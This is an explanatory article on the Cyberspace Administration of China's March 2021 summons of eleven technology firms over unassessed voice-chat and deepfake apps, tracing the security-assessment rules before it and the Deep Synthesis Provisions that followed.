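# China's March 2021 summons of eleven technology firms over voice-chat apps and deepfakes

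## The rules and powers in place before 2021

In March 2021 Chinese regulators summoned eleven technology firms, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Kuaishou, over voice-chat apps and deepfake tools that had gone online without a compulsory security assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content, announced the meetings on 18 March. A deepfake is a realistic but fake image, video or voice recording made with deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most modern AI. The assessment requirement had existed for a little over two years, and regulators had been summoning firms to reprimand them since before it was introduced.

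### The regulators

The CAC dates from 2014. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, describes it as one organisation with two nameplates: it sits inside the Communist Party's bureaucracy and also has an identity within the government. Its core business has always been online content, but it has also taken on cybersecurity and data policy. The national body has offices below it in the provinces and cities. The CAC's procedural rules, translated in DigiChina's *Regulations for Internet Content Management Administration Law Enforcement Procedures* (2017), assign ordinary penalty cases to the city offices, large and complex ones to the provincial offices, and cases of national scope to the national body.

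The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police ministry, helps supervise internet services, and its network extends to the county level. A ministerial decree in force since 1 November 2018 lets police enter a firm's offices and computer rooms and copy its records. Inspectors check, among other things, whether the firm keeps user logs and helps with criminal investigations, according to DigiChina's *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018).

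### The 2018 Assessment Regulation

The rule that the eleven firms had not followed, here called the 2018 Assessment Regulation, took effect on 30 November 2018. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, provides the full text in its *Translation* (2018). The regulation applies to online services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity". Whether a firm has any obligations to regulators under it depends on that phrase, here called the public-opinion test.

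Under Article 2, the phrase covers forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short video, streaming, information sharing and mini-apps. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could stir people to take part in particular activities. A service can qualify with any number of users and without carrying political content. A voice-chat app is plainly a chat room. Face-swap tools are harder to classify. An app that only alters a video on someone's own phone is not on the list, but one that lets users post the result very probably is.

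Five circumstances set off the duty, and the deadline for the report depends on which of them applies.

| Trigger (Article 3) | Report due (Article 7) |
|---|---|
| A service that meets the test goes online, or an existing service adds a function that meets it | Before launch |
| New technology changes a service enough to alter greatly its public-opinion properties or mobilisation capacity | Before launch |
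| Marked growth in users has the same effect | Within 30 working days |
| Unlawful or harmful information has spread, and existing safeguards struggle to contain it | Within 30 working days |
| A CAC office or police body at city level or above demands an assessment in writing | Within 30 working days |

A firm must conduct a security assessment without waiting to be asked. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media policy, translated the key words as "must voluntarily conduct security evaluations", which can mislead an English reader because the assessment is compulsory.

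Article 5 lists eight things for a firm to examine. Two are its staffing for security and content review and how it verifies users' real identities. A third is its record-keeping, which covers accounts, times of use, network addresses, device hardware and what users publish. A fourth is its controls on unlawful content, including in comments, group names and nicknames. A fifth is how it protects personal data, stops unlawful information from spreading, and guards against "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". The last three are its complaint handling, its arrangements for giving technical and data support to the CAC, and its arrangements for giving the same support to the police and state security bodies. Much of the wording is suited to written posts, and the regulation gives no separate guidance for live speech, which moderators cannot read before it is heard.

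If the firm finds a weakness, it must fix it. It then submits a written report through a national online platform to the CAC office and the police, at city level or above. Officials review the report on paper. They can ask for an explanation, or order the firm to repeat the assessment by a set date if the method was clearly unsuitable (Article 8). They can also inspect the premises if they think it necessary, in principle jointly and without disturbing normal business (Article 9). For services with relatively major risks to national security or public order, provincial or higher authorities bring in experts (Article 10). No article requires a firm to wait for permission before launching.

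Under the 2018 regulation, a firm assesses itself or hires a third party to do it, and is responsible for the result. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) used nearly the same test in its 2017 rule on new technology in online news, *互联网新闻信息服务新技术新应用安全评估管理规定*, but under that rule the CAC and its provincial offices organise the assessment themselves. The 2018 regulation also covers a far wider range of services.

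The regulation's sanctions are limited, and it sets no fine of its own. If officials find that a firm has not done an assessment, Article 12 directs them to tell it to do one. If the firm refuses, Article 13 directs them to warn the public on the national platform that the service carries security risks, and to supervise and inspect it. They punish any unlawful activity they find "according to the law", which means under some other law.

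The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 sets fines for several of the failings that an assessment is supposed to catch. According to DigiChina's *Translation* of the text in force in 2021, a firm that does not verify its users' identities faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (up to about $77,000 at the time) if it refuses to correct this or the case is serious. It can also lose its licence or its website. Obstructing an inspection carries the same range of fines. Losing a licence is a much more serious threat to a company of Tencent's size than these trivial fines. The law has since changed, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a 2025 version.

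When the regulation came out, DigiChina noted that it added no new limits on what people may post, and argued that the CAC cares more about outcomes than processes. DigiChina's view was that the agency could watch how different firms solve the same problem, see what works and revise its rules. David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, took "security" to mean the party's political security. He argued that the leadership had repeatedly found itself reacting to new platforms such as Weibo and WeChat, and wanted to get ahead of the next one. The triggers for new technology and rapid growth fit that reading well, as does the item about losing control of mobilisation. Bandurski went too far in setting data protection aside, since Article 5 includes it, though only as part of one of eight items.

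### How deepfakes came under the same duty

The 2018 regulation does not mention deepfakes, which became a public issue in China three months after it took effect. In February 2019, as Sheehan recounts, an internet user calling himself "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from the 1994 television series *Legend of the Condor Heroes* in which he had replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another star, Yang Mi. The clip went viral and set off arguments about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI. He took it down and apologised within two days.

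The legislature acted first. In April 2019, a subcommittee working on the civil code announced an amendment to the section on likeness rights, which cover the use of a person's image. The amendment banned infringing those rights by "using information technology fabrication". The subcommittee explained that "some ministries" had raised the issue of face-swapping. The amendment helped people whose faces had been misused, but it did little to help regulators examine an app before its release.

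The face-swap app Zao appeared in August 2019 and within days was the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. The press and the public worried about privacy and fabricated news, and journalists asked the deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) how he would regulate the app. That November the CAC, with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator, issued the *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (the 2019 Audiovisual Provisions), the first rules from a Chinese regulator aimed at deepfakes. They took effect on 1 January 2020.

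Sheehan thinks the 2019 rules on online audio and video services were probably a hurried answer to the outcry over Zao. The timing supports him, as does a commentary that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reposted on its website, which praised the agency for meeting the public's urgent demands. The official explanation was broader. In the CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), a set of questions and answers for the press, an unnamed official did not mention Zao, but cited an audience of 759 million online video users and warned that deepfake technology was concentrating and amplifying existing risks, including those to political security.

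The provisions cover services that let the public make audio and video as well as those that publish it, so a pure editing tool comes within their scope. Four duties matter for what happened in 2021:

- Under Article 10, a firm that uses deep learning, virtual reality or similar new technology to launch an audio or video service with "media properties or social mobilisation functions", or to add such functions, must carry out a security assessment under the relevant state rules.
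- Article 11 requires a conspicuous label on audio or video that is not genuine and that someone has made with such technology. It also bans using the technology for fake news.
- Article 12 obliges firms to deploy tools that detect unlawful and non-genuine recordings. On finding an unlabelled fake, the firm must stop transmitting it at once and may resume only after labelling it.
- Article 13 adds a system for rebutting rumours that users spread by means of synthetic images, sound or video.

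Article 10 has no procedure of its own. The 2018 Assessment Regulation, which already had a trigger for new technology, was the obvious set of "relevant state rules" for a firm to follow, although Article 10's wording differs a little from the public-opinion test ("media" in place of "public opinion"). Face-swap apps and chat rooms therefore had to file the same paperwork with the same offices. As with the 2018 regulation, penalties come only from other laws (Article 18).

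Article 11 requires labels only on content that is not genuine. Early reports made the duty sound broader. According to Reuters' *China announces new rules for online video and audio content* (2019), any use of AI or virtual reality needed a clear mark. The provisions do not define "not genuine", so a beauty filter might or might not count. Sheehan found the scope vague, perhaps on purpose, and sees the provisions as a crude preview of later rules, including the Deep Synthesis Provisions of 2022.

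### The regulatory interview

The Chinese term for the meetings of March 2021 is *yuetan*, usually translated as "regulatory interview" or "regulatory talk". In a *yuetan*, an authority calls in a firm, states its failings and demands that it correct them.

The CAC was summoning internet firms before it had rules for doing so. In February and April 2015 it called in the leaders of two large web portals, Netease and Sina, according to *Errant portals will face warning* (Su, 2015), a report in the state-run *China Daily*. On 28 April the CAC published a short set of rules for interviewing online news services, which took effect that June. The rules listed nine kinds of problem that could lead to a summons and required at least two officers to attend and keep a record. *中国におけるオンラインニュース管理規定* (Yamamoto, 2016), a Japanese study of Chinese rules on online news, quotes the two most important articles.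 Article 2 defines the interview as an administrative act in which officials respond to a serious violation by calling in the person responsible, giving a warning, pointing out problems and ordering correction, and Article 9 forbids the firm to refuse the interview.

Those rules applied only to news services. Two years later, the Cybersecurity Law gave authorities a wider basis for interviewing companies. Article 56 lets authorities at the provincial level or above call in a network operator's legal representative or person in charge for an interview if they discover "a relatively large security risk" or a security incident on the network. The operator must then make corrections as required and remove the hidden danger. Officials do not have to show that harm has occurred, and the law does not define "relatively large."

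An interview is not formally a penalty. Article 56 is in the law's chapter on monitoring and emergency response, while the fines are in the chapter on legal responsibility. The CAC's 2017 procedure rules also make interviews and penalties separate steps. Under Article 35, officials may hold an interview before they decide on a penalty, and must write up a transcript. Xiao, in a 2024 law-journal article on copyright enforcement, lists regulatory talks separately from administrative penalties and calls the talks "extra-judicial". Ng, writing in 2026 about competition law, places the interview between administrative guidance and administrative investigation, with no direct legal effect of its own.

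Under the CAC's texts, an interview is more than guidance, because the firm may not decline the meeting and both Article 56 and the 2015 rules require it to correct what officials tell it to correct. Yet the firm lacks the protections that come with a penalty. The 2017 rules require only a transcript for an interview, while before a penalty they require written notice of the facts and legal grounds, a chance to reply and, if the fine is large, a right to a hearing.

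Supporters value the interview for being quick and fairly friendly. Chen Xinxin, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told *China Daily* in 2015 that it reduces misunderstanding because companies learn the reasons for a rule and officials hear what makes it hard to follow. He pointed to similar systems in tourism, environmental protection and public security. Ng adds that interviews are inexpensive and let a firm correct its practices before a problem becomes established.

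His main objection is that a firm may treat the talk as an easy way to delay. Provincial and city market regulators interviewed the travel platform Ctrip twice in 2025 over its treatment of hotels and other merchants, and it made no real changes. The national market regulator opened an investigation in January 2026 and imposed a penalty of 5.18 billion yuan that July. Ctrip was dealing with local competition officials, who had little power over a national platform. The CAC has more power because it can get an app removed from app stores.

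Most interviews do not lead to such drastic measures. In 2025 local CAC branches summoned 5,811 websites and platforms and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). Even if every fine followed an interview, about ten interviews in eleven ended without a fine. Firms often make concessions voluntarily. After a meeting with the CAC's Beijing office, Weibo took down its lists of top searches and trending topics for a week, according to Sixth Tone's *Don’t Highlight the Hype, Internet Office Tells Weibo*.

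ByteDance, one of the eleven firms summoned in 2021, had already faced both mild and severe regulatory action. Its app Toutiao, which uses an algorithm to choose news stories for each reader, was China's most popular news app by 2016. In December 2017, Sheehan writes, the CAC's Beijing office summoned managers of Toutiao and another app for spreading vulgar content and running a news platform without a permit. Two days later, Toutiao closed its "Society" channel and replaced it as the default with a "New Era" channel, which was named after a Xi Jinping slogan and filled with news that fit it.

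This satisfied the regulators only briefly. In late March 2018 the state broadcaster accused Toutiao of showing users illegal medical advertisements. In April the CAC and the broadcasting regulator each summoned representatives of Toutiao and Kuaishou, a short-video app whose owner was also among the eleven firms summoned in 2021. Within days, the CAC had Toutiao removed from app stores for three weeks and several other apps made unavailable for shorter periods. The broadcasting regulator permanently shut another ByteDance app, Neihan Duanzi, which people used to share jokes.

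When the CAC introduced its interview rules in 2015, an official said that portals would face heavier punishment if they failed to improve after several summonses. In April 2018, however, the download ban on ByteDance's news app came only days after the interview, which was hardly enough time for the company to rebuild how the app selected news. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to bring the company's algorithms into line with national values.

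## February and March 2021: the apps, the notice and the eleven firms

### Clubhouse and its Chinese copies

Clubhouse is an American social audio app where users join live conversations in virtual rooms and raise a hand to speak. In early 2021 it was invitation-only, and anyone in mainland China needed an Apple account from outside the mainland to download it. It attracted little attention there until 31 January, when Elon Musk joined and promoted it on Twitter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Clubhouse clone Duihuaba removed from app stores two weeks after launch*. People were soon selling invitation codes on Chinese shopping sites for 150 to 400 yuan (about $23 to $62), Quartz reported.

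For about a week, mainland users could talk uncensored on Clubhouse with people in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere. They discussed the detention camps in Xinjiang, Hong Kong independence and relations with Taiwan. A Clubhouse room could hold 8,000 people, while WeChat, China's main messaging app, limited groups to 500. *Why a weekend spent on Clubhouse was monumental for many Chinese users* (2021), an essay from DFRLab, a research group on online disinformation, cites the WeChat limit as a sign of how wary the government has long been of platforms that could help people mobilise.

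On 8 February Clubhouse users began to get connection errors unless they used a virtual private network to get round the block, according to DW's *China blocks Clubhouse app, users say* (2021). The China Project's *Clubhouse blocked in China after uncensored chats attract thousands* reported that Weibo censored the main hashtags, the marketplace Taobao took down invitations, and a group about the app with nearly 14,000 members on the social site Douban went offline.

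Chinese firms had started copying Clubhouse before China blocked it. Inke, a livestreaming company listed in Hong Kong, had the idea for its version on 3 February and released it a week later as Duihuaba ("Let's Talk"). Xiaomi, the smartphone maker, had just announced the end of Mi Talk, a ten-year-old messaging app that once competed with WeChat. A week later it brought the app back as an invitation-only voice service for professionals, according to Chen's *Chinese Clubhouse followers flock to the race, but now what?* The financial data firm Jingdata began testing an app called Capital Coffee on 21 February, and Kuaishou had an invitation-based app called Feichuan. A start-up in Tianjin released a near-copy called Now, according to Shen and Shen's *Chinese Copycats Rush in as Clubhouse is Blocked in China* (2021).

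At least a dozen such apps had appeared in the month to early March, according to a Reuters report carried by the technology site Gadgets 360. The head of iiMedia Research, a Chinese consultancy, estimated that more than 100 teams were exploring the field.

China already had social audio apps, and regulators had tolerated them under supervision. Lizhi, a Chinese audio company, had run a voice-chat app called Zhiya since 2013. It required users to register under their real names, paid staff to listen in every room and used AI to find pornography and politically sensitive talk. Regulators took Zhiya down briefly in 2019 and let it return after Lizhi made changes. Lizhi was not one of the eleven firms summoned in March 2021, which suggests that regulators objected more to voice chat they had not checked than to voice chat itself.

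### Avatarify

Avatarify, which animates a still photograph of a face, attracted the most attention of any deepfake app that month. It went viral on 17 February and had more than 1.5 million downloads by the time it was removed from Apple's Chinese store on 2 March, according to Global Times' *Chinese regulator summons major internet platforms for talks on content authenticity* (2021). The state-run newspaper attributed the removal to worries about privacy. The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping App Avatarify Removed Amid Privacy and Rights Violations* (2021) also cites copyright and the risk that people would use the animations to fool face-recognition systems. Neither account establishes whether Apple acted on an official order.

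Such an order would have had a precedent. In 2020 the CAC said it had ordered the removal of Reface, an app that puts a user's face into film scenes, along with other apps it accused of spreading "politically harmful content". When the South China Morning Post published *Censorship sweep punishes deepfake app Reface and online school Xueersi*, Reface was no longer in Tencent's and Xiaomi's Android app stores but was still in Apple's.

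### The notice of 18 March

The CAC published its notice on its WeChat account on Thursday 18 March, five and a half weeks after the Clubhouse block. The stated purpose was to "safeguard national security, social order, and the public interest", as translated in Radio Free Asia's *China Clamps Down on Software Used to Disguise Voiceprints*. The CAC's specific complaint was that the firms had voice-chat software, or applications involving deepfake technology, that had not been through the security assessment. It did not accuse any of them of hosting a particular unlawful conversation or fake video.

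The firms had to comply with the Cybersecurity Law, assess their own services, improve their risk controls and take "effective rectification measures" for any hazards they found. According to Shen's *Beijing sharpens focus on deepfake use, social audio apps*, they also had to submit the results to the regulators. They had to report plans for any new service or function that met the public-opinion test, which CGTN's *Chinese regulators talk with Alibaba, Tencent on internet deepfakes* (2021) translated as having "the attributes of public opinion" or an ability "to mobilize society". The CAC and the police promised more inspections.

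Reports differ on who had to give notice of new functions. Reuters and Shen describe an instruction to the eleven firms, while Caixin Global's *Clubhouse Knockoffs, ‘Deepfakers’ Land on Cyber Regulator’s Radar* (2021) says it applied to all app makers. The legal difference is slight, because the 2018 Assessment Regulation already required every firm to report before launching such a service.

The other demands were not new either. The 2018 regulation names chat rooms, and the 2019 Audiovisual Provisions had required an assessment for deepfake services since January 2020, as Li, Bhattacherjee and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *DDD (Digital Data Deception) Technology Watch Newsletter* two months after the summons. Seneca ESG's *CAC, MPS Speak to Alibaba, Tencent, Bytedance and other Eight Firms* (2021), a summary drawn from the Chinese press, misleadingly explains the assessments by saying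 that earlier regulations had not listed the new technologies.

### The eleven firms

*Chinese Regulators Tell Alibaba, ByteDance, Nine Others to Clean Up Deepfakes* (Xu, 2021) lists all eleven firms. Press accounts of the notice do not match each firm to an offending product, so the third column below is based on what journalists knew about the firms' apps at the time.

| Firm | Main business | Product that may have drew attention |
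|---|---|---|
| Inke | Livestreaming | Duihuaba, launched in February (Caixin Global) |
| Xiaomi | Smartphones | Mi Talk, relaunched for voice (Shen) |
| Kuaishou | Short video | Feichuan, an invitation-based audio app (Reuters) |
| Jingdata | Financial data | Capital Coffee, an audio app in testing (Chen) |
| Quyan | Photo editing | A face-swap feature (Caixin Global) |
| ByteDance | Short video and news | An audio app in early development (Reuters) |
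| Alibaba | E-commerce | An audio app reportedly in development (Chen) |
| Tencent | Messaging and games | An audio app reportedly in development (Chen) |
| Ximalaya | Podcasts | None identified |
| NetEase Cloud Music | Music streaming | None identified |
| Yunzhanghu | A tax app, according to Xu | None identified |

Only the first five firms are known to have had a product that people outside the company were using or testing. The explanation in the table is weak for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, because the assessment was due before a service went online, and a firm with an app still in early development had not yet missed that deadline. Perhaps the regulators wanted to reach these three before they launched, or perhaps they had existing products in mind. Tencent, for instance, sold face-swapping and face-altering services to developers through its cloud business, and in the summer of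 2020 it offered composite graduation photographs to students who had missed their ceremonies because of the pandemic. Li and colleagues describe these services but do not connect them with the summons.

Apple Daily's *Chinese regulators to meet tech and web firms over security threats* (2021) gives a different list, with Avatarify in place of Quyan. Xu and Caixin both name Quyan, and Caixin describes its face-swap feature in some detail, so Apple Daily probably mistook one face app for the other.

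### Who held the meetings

Accounts of the meetings also conflict. Reuters, as carried by Gadgets 360 (2021), reported that the CAC and the public security ministry (MPS) met the companies. Xu writes that the two national bodies asked their local bureaus in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Guangdong to hold the talks. Caixin refers to an "upcoming round of meetings", and Apple Daily also describes them as still to come.

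Xu's version is the most likely because it is the most specific and its five places match where the firms are. Alibaba has its headquarters in Zhejiang, Tencent in Guangdong and Ximalaya in Shanghai. Xu's version also agrees with the summary by the official news agency Xinhua, carried in China Daily's *China strengthens security assessment of voice software, apps involving 'deepfake' tech* (2021), which attributes the summons to "cyberspace regulators and police departments" without naming the national bodies. If the CAC and the ministry directed local offices to meet the firms, a journalist could easily have shortened this to say that the two bodies met the firms themselves. The arrangement was also lawful, since all five places have the provincial rank that the Cybersecurity Law requires for an interview.

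Xinhua and the state broadcaster CGTN both reported that the talks had already taken place. Caixin and Apple Daily expected future meetings, perhaps because Chinese verbs have no tense. Most probably the eleven firms attended several local meetings shortly before 18 March, and the CAC then announced the meetings together.

### What Inke owed before launching Duihuaba

Inke's short-lived Duihuaba is the best documented of the apps. Its developers told the Chinese technology site 36Kr that they had built it in four days. RADII reported that Inke's chairman, Feng Yousheng, said it took six days, including testing. The app reached the app stores on 10 or 11 February.

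The 2018 regulation clearly applied to Duihuaba, which consisted of chat rooms, one of the services the regulation lists. Because the app was a new service, the report was due before launch. Its small size did not exempt it, though it had only about 4,000 registered users and 1,000 active ones by 20 February.

Inke should have worked through the regulation's eight items for this app before 10 February. Some would have been easy for a livestreaming company that already had moderators and user accounts. Inke needed to show how it checked speakers' identities, and that it kept records of who had used the app, when, and from what device and network address. It also needed controls on room names, nicknames and speech, a channel for complaints, and arrangements for giving data to the CAC and the police.

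Live speech was difficult to moderate because moderators could not screen it in advance. Zhiya put a listener in every room, and Inke would have needed to do the same or something similar. Quartz expected any Chinese version of Clubhouse to need censors and limits on the size of its rooms.

Inke had to fix any weaknesses it found, then file a written report with the local CAC office and police through the national platform. It did not have to wait for a reply before launching, so a firm could in principle build an app in four days, assess it on the fifth and launch it on the sixth. Officials would learn whether the assessment was adequate only when they read the report. The summons indicates that Inke filed either no report or one that the regulators did not accept as an assessment.

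On Saturday 20 February the venture capitalist Allen Zhu and the technology billionaire Zhou Yahui took part in a discussion on Duihuaba that made it one of the most talked-about Clubhouse substitutes in China. The app disappeared from the app stores on Monday night. An Inke spokeswoman said the company had realised that the technology and the form of the product needed more work. The app had been built in under a week, so this may have been the full explanation. No evidence has emerged that an official telephoned the company, though the timing invites that suspicion.

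Duihuaba had been out of the app stores for more than three weeks when the CAC named Inke. With the summons, the CAC took the first step that the regulation sets out for a firm that has skipped its assessment, and the publicity added pressure.

### Why the regulators acted

National security, social order and the public interest can justify almost any intervention, so journalists and commentators looked for a more specific motive.

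Caixin Global reported that the CAC was worried about the apps' capacity to sway opinion and mobilise people. It distinguished the summons from the competition cases of the same months because the agency mainly regulates content. The notice supports this explanation, since both the skipped assessments and the duty to report new functions depend on the public-opinion test. Deepfakes also fit, because some people had used Quyan to put politicians' faces into videos that went viral.

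The CAC also reportedly made LinkedIn, the American professional network, suspend new sign-ups in China for 30 days that month and evaluate itself because it had censored too little, according to the rights group Freedom House. The encrypted messaging app Signal appeared to stop working in mainland China in the week of the summons. The political scientist Wu Qiang told Apple Daily that new apps were a potential threat as the Communist Party prepared for its centenary that July. Caixin noted that the blocking of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube a decade earlier had also led to a wave of Chinese copies, including Weibo. In 2021 regulators stepped in while most of the new copies were still small or unfinished.

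The news agencies AFP and AP placed the summons within the government's campaign against large technology companies. AFP's report, published in MySinchew as *China summons tech giants over ‘deep fakes’, internet security* (2021), lists the halted $34 billion share sale by Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, fines on twelve companies the week before for breaking monopoly rules, and Xi Jinping's warning that Monday about the risks of "platform" companies. AP's report, published in The Independent as *China summons technology firms over voice software security*, also mentions the fines. The campaign may well explain why the CAC made the meetings public and why the firms could expect little sympathy. It does not explain the choice of firms, since Jingdata and Quyan were hardly giants and the demands had nothing to do with competition.

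Wang Peng, an associate professor at Renmin University in Beijing, stressed harm to the public. He told Global Times that deepfakes make it hard for law enforcers to judge whether a recording is genuine evidence, and he called the talks "overdue" as a way to protect consumers' rights and public safety. The CAC did cite the public interest, and protecting personal data is part of the assessment. But the reported demands don't include labels or detection tools, which the 2019 Audiovisual Provisions already required. A regulator mainly worried about deception would probably have stressed them. Wang's argument also doesn't cover the voice-chat apps, which account for most of the products journalists could identify.

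Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, described the summons as a move against software that disguises voices. Some Chinese users who stayed on Clubhouse after the block were altering their voices to avoid being identified by the authorities. This is the weakest of the four explanations. Radio Free Asia seems to have merged voice-chat apps and deepfake applications, which are separate categories in the other accounts of the notice, and none of the eleven firms had a known voice-disguising product at issue. A technician told the broadcaster that platforms would have to keep voiceprints of all their users, but the reported demands don't include this. The assessment does cover checks on users' real identities, so it would have made anonymous speech harder on any app that complied, even for users who disguised their voices.

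Control of speech is the explanation that fits the most evidence. It accounts for both kinds of app, the legal test and the timing.

### What happened to the firms

The firms did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. No assessment report from any of the eleven has become public, and no fine or other penalty arising from the summons has been announced. There is also no public account of which apps, if any, the firms changed or dropped because of the summons.

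The silence is hard to interpret because the 2018 regulation does not provide for publishing assessments and reserves public warnings for firms that refuse to carry one out. There would be no public record whether the eleven firms complied, filed perfunctory reports, or quietly abandoned products that were not doing well anyway. The CAC has since been more open about some of its enforcement. In September 2025 it published ten sample cases, one of which concerned the assessment duty for deep synthesis, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*.

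## From the summons to the Deep Synthesis Provisions, 2021 to January 2023

The summons is often described as a precursor to the Deep Synthesis Provisions, the rules on AI-generated and AI-edited media that Chinese regulators signed on 25 November 2022. It came before the Provisions, although the Communist Party's leadership had called for rules on deepfakes three months before the summons. Parts of the Provisions use the same legal test that regulators applied in the summons, but there is very little evidence that the summons led to the Provisions.

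### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

Preparatory work began two years before the summons. In early 2019, Sheehan writes, the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include companies, universities and government bodies, to set up a committee on AI and online content. Deepfakes were one of the committee's first subjects, along with recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user of an app sees. In January 2020 the committee began asking companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes.

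Tencent, later one of the eleven firms, tried to replace the term "deepfake" with "deep synthesis". In May 2020 its in-house policy institute, Tencent Research Institute, published a report calling "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" name for AI-generated content in general. The institute described uses for the technology in entertainment, education and healthcare. It accepted that people could also use it for fraud, misinformation and election interference, but advised governments not to rush into regulation. This position suited Tencent, which owns games, film and streaming businesses. Sheehan nevertheless considers the report well researched, and he found that state media had never used the term "deep synthesis" before its publication.

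The party leadership was still using the word "deepfakes" in December 2020, when the Central Committee issued an outline of the legislation it wanted by 2025. The outline's section on the internet called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan credits the CAC with getting both subjects included. The CAC therefore already had instructions to write deepfake rules when it summoned the eleven firms in March 2021.

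The draft provisions came out in January 2022 under the new name, "deep synthesis". Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent lobbied for the change or regulators adopted the term on their own. Soon after the summons, Zuo Xiaodong, vice president of the China Information Security Research Institute, warned that "misuse of deepfakes can have serious consequences", according to Macau Business' *Potential risks of “deepfake” tech warned by regulators, experts*. When the draft came out, he called "deep synthesis" a neutral term that suited the technology's good uses, such as film production and trying on clothes digitally, according to Global Times' *China mulls regulations for deep synthesis technology* (2022).

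Tencent may have regretted its success, because the rules cover AI-written text, music, image enhancement and virtual scenes as well as fake faces and voices. Sheehan suggests that the institute's long list of applications may have encouraged regulators to widen the scope, though he acknowledges that they may have intended to anyway.

### The 2021 algorithm rules and the origin of algorithm filing

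The CAC regulated recommendation algorithms first. It published draft rules on 27 August 2021, five months after the summons, and signed the final rules with three other agencies on 31 December. They took effect on 1 March 2022. The rules also cover algorithms that generate or synthesise content (Article 2), so they applied to face-swap apps ten months before the Deep Synthesis Provisions did.

Their main innovation was algorithm filing, which created a public register of algorithms. Article 24 of the text issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China applies to any provider that meets the public-opinion test, the same condition that triggers the 2018 assessment duty. Within ten working days of starting its service, the provider must submit its name, the service's form and field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it proposes to make public. Officials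 then have 30 working days to register a complete filing and issue a number. Article 27 separately requires the security assessment, so a firm launching a new service that meets the test must report on its security before launch and file its algorithm shortly afterwards.

Sheehan found several possible sources for the idea of filing, and the summons is not among them. Chinese authorities have long kept registers of many things, from construction projects to books, and the CAC set one up for blockchain services in 2019. The legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed a register of algorithms in 2016, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. While the CAC was consulting on its algorithm rules, an expert also pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

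Sheehan thinks the self-assessment reports in the register are probably modelled on the 2018 Assessment Regulation, the rule that the eleven firms had ignored. The first public entries, in August 2022, contained only a simple description of each algorithm, but firms had to give the CAC much more in private, including lists of their training datasets.

Under the algorithm rules, a firm that fails to file and then refuses to correct this faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,600 to $16,000 at the time). The rules set no fine of their own for skipping the security assessment and refer officials to other laws.

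### What the Deep Synthesis Provisions require

The CAC released its draft of the Provisions on 28 January 2022 and took comments for a month. The CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) signed the final version that November. It was published on 11 December and took effect on 10 January 2023. Some works, such as *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), date the Provisions from their publication in December.

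Police had taken part in the 2021 summons, but the draft named only the CAC and its local offices as supervisors. The final version also gives supervisory duties to the police and the telecommunications authorities. The summons may not be the reason for this change, since the MPS had also co-issued the 2018 regulation and the final algorithm rules, and Sheehan notes that other ministries often become co-issuers late in the CAC's drafting process.

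**Security assessments.** Article 20, one of two assessment duties in the Provisions, requires an assessment "according to relevant state rules" when a firm launches a product, application or function that meets the public-opinion test. Shen reported that the CAC told the eleven firms to do essentially this in March 2021. The 2018 regulation already required such assessments, so Article 20 mainly confirms that the duty extends to every kind of synthetic media.

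Article 15 requires firms to assess any model, template or similar tool that generates or edits faces, voices or other biometric information, whether or not the service meets the public-opinion test. The same applies to tools for making objects or scenes that may affect national security or the national image. A face-swap service that gives users no way to post their videos would probably fall outside the 2018 regulation, but it still needs an Article 15 assessment. So do firms that supply the technology to other developers, as Tencent was doing through its cloud business. However, Article 15 sets no deadline and does not require firms to send the results to anyone.

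**Consent.** Under Article 14, a firm that offers face or voice editing must prompt its users to inform the person whose face or voice they are editing and to get that person's separate consent. Sixth Tone's *China Passes Landmark Regulation Targeting ‘Deepfakes’* instead describes a duty on companies to obtain consent from their users. The draft had covered only "significant" editing functions. Regulators removed that word from the final Chinese text, so the duty also applies to minor edits, but the English translation, Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, still includes it.

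Article 16 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to add a technical mark that does not interfere with use to everything users generate or edit with their services. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label on content that might confuse or mislead the public, including swapped faces, imitated voices and text from chatbots. The draft provisions had required a conspicuous label on all such content, whether or not it could mislead anyone. Article 18 forbids anyone from removing or hiding the marks.

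Article 13 requires app stores to check whether a deep synthesis app has met its assessment and filing duties. If an app has broken the rules, the store must refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it. A firm may file its algorithm up to ten working days after its service starts, and officials can take another 30 to register it, but the store has to check the filing when it reviews the app for listing. A cautious store might therefore reject a new app whose developer has broken no rules.

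Article 21 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions lets officials require a firm to suspend new user registrations, information updates or other services if they find a "relatively large" information security risk. The Cybersecurity Law uses almost the same threshold for calling a firm to an interview, so since 2023 a risk that would justify a summons has also been enough to stop a deep synthesis service from taking new users.

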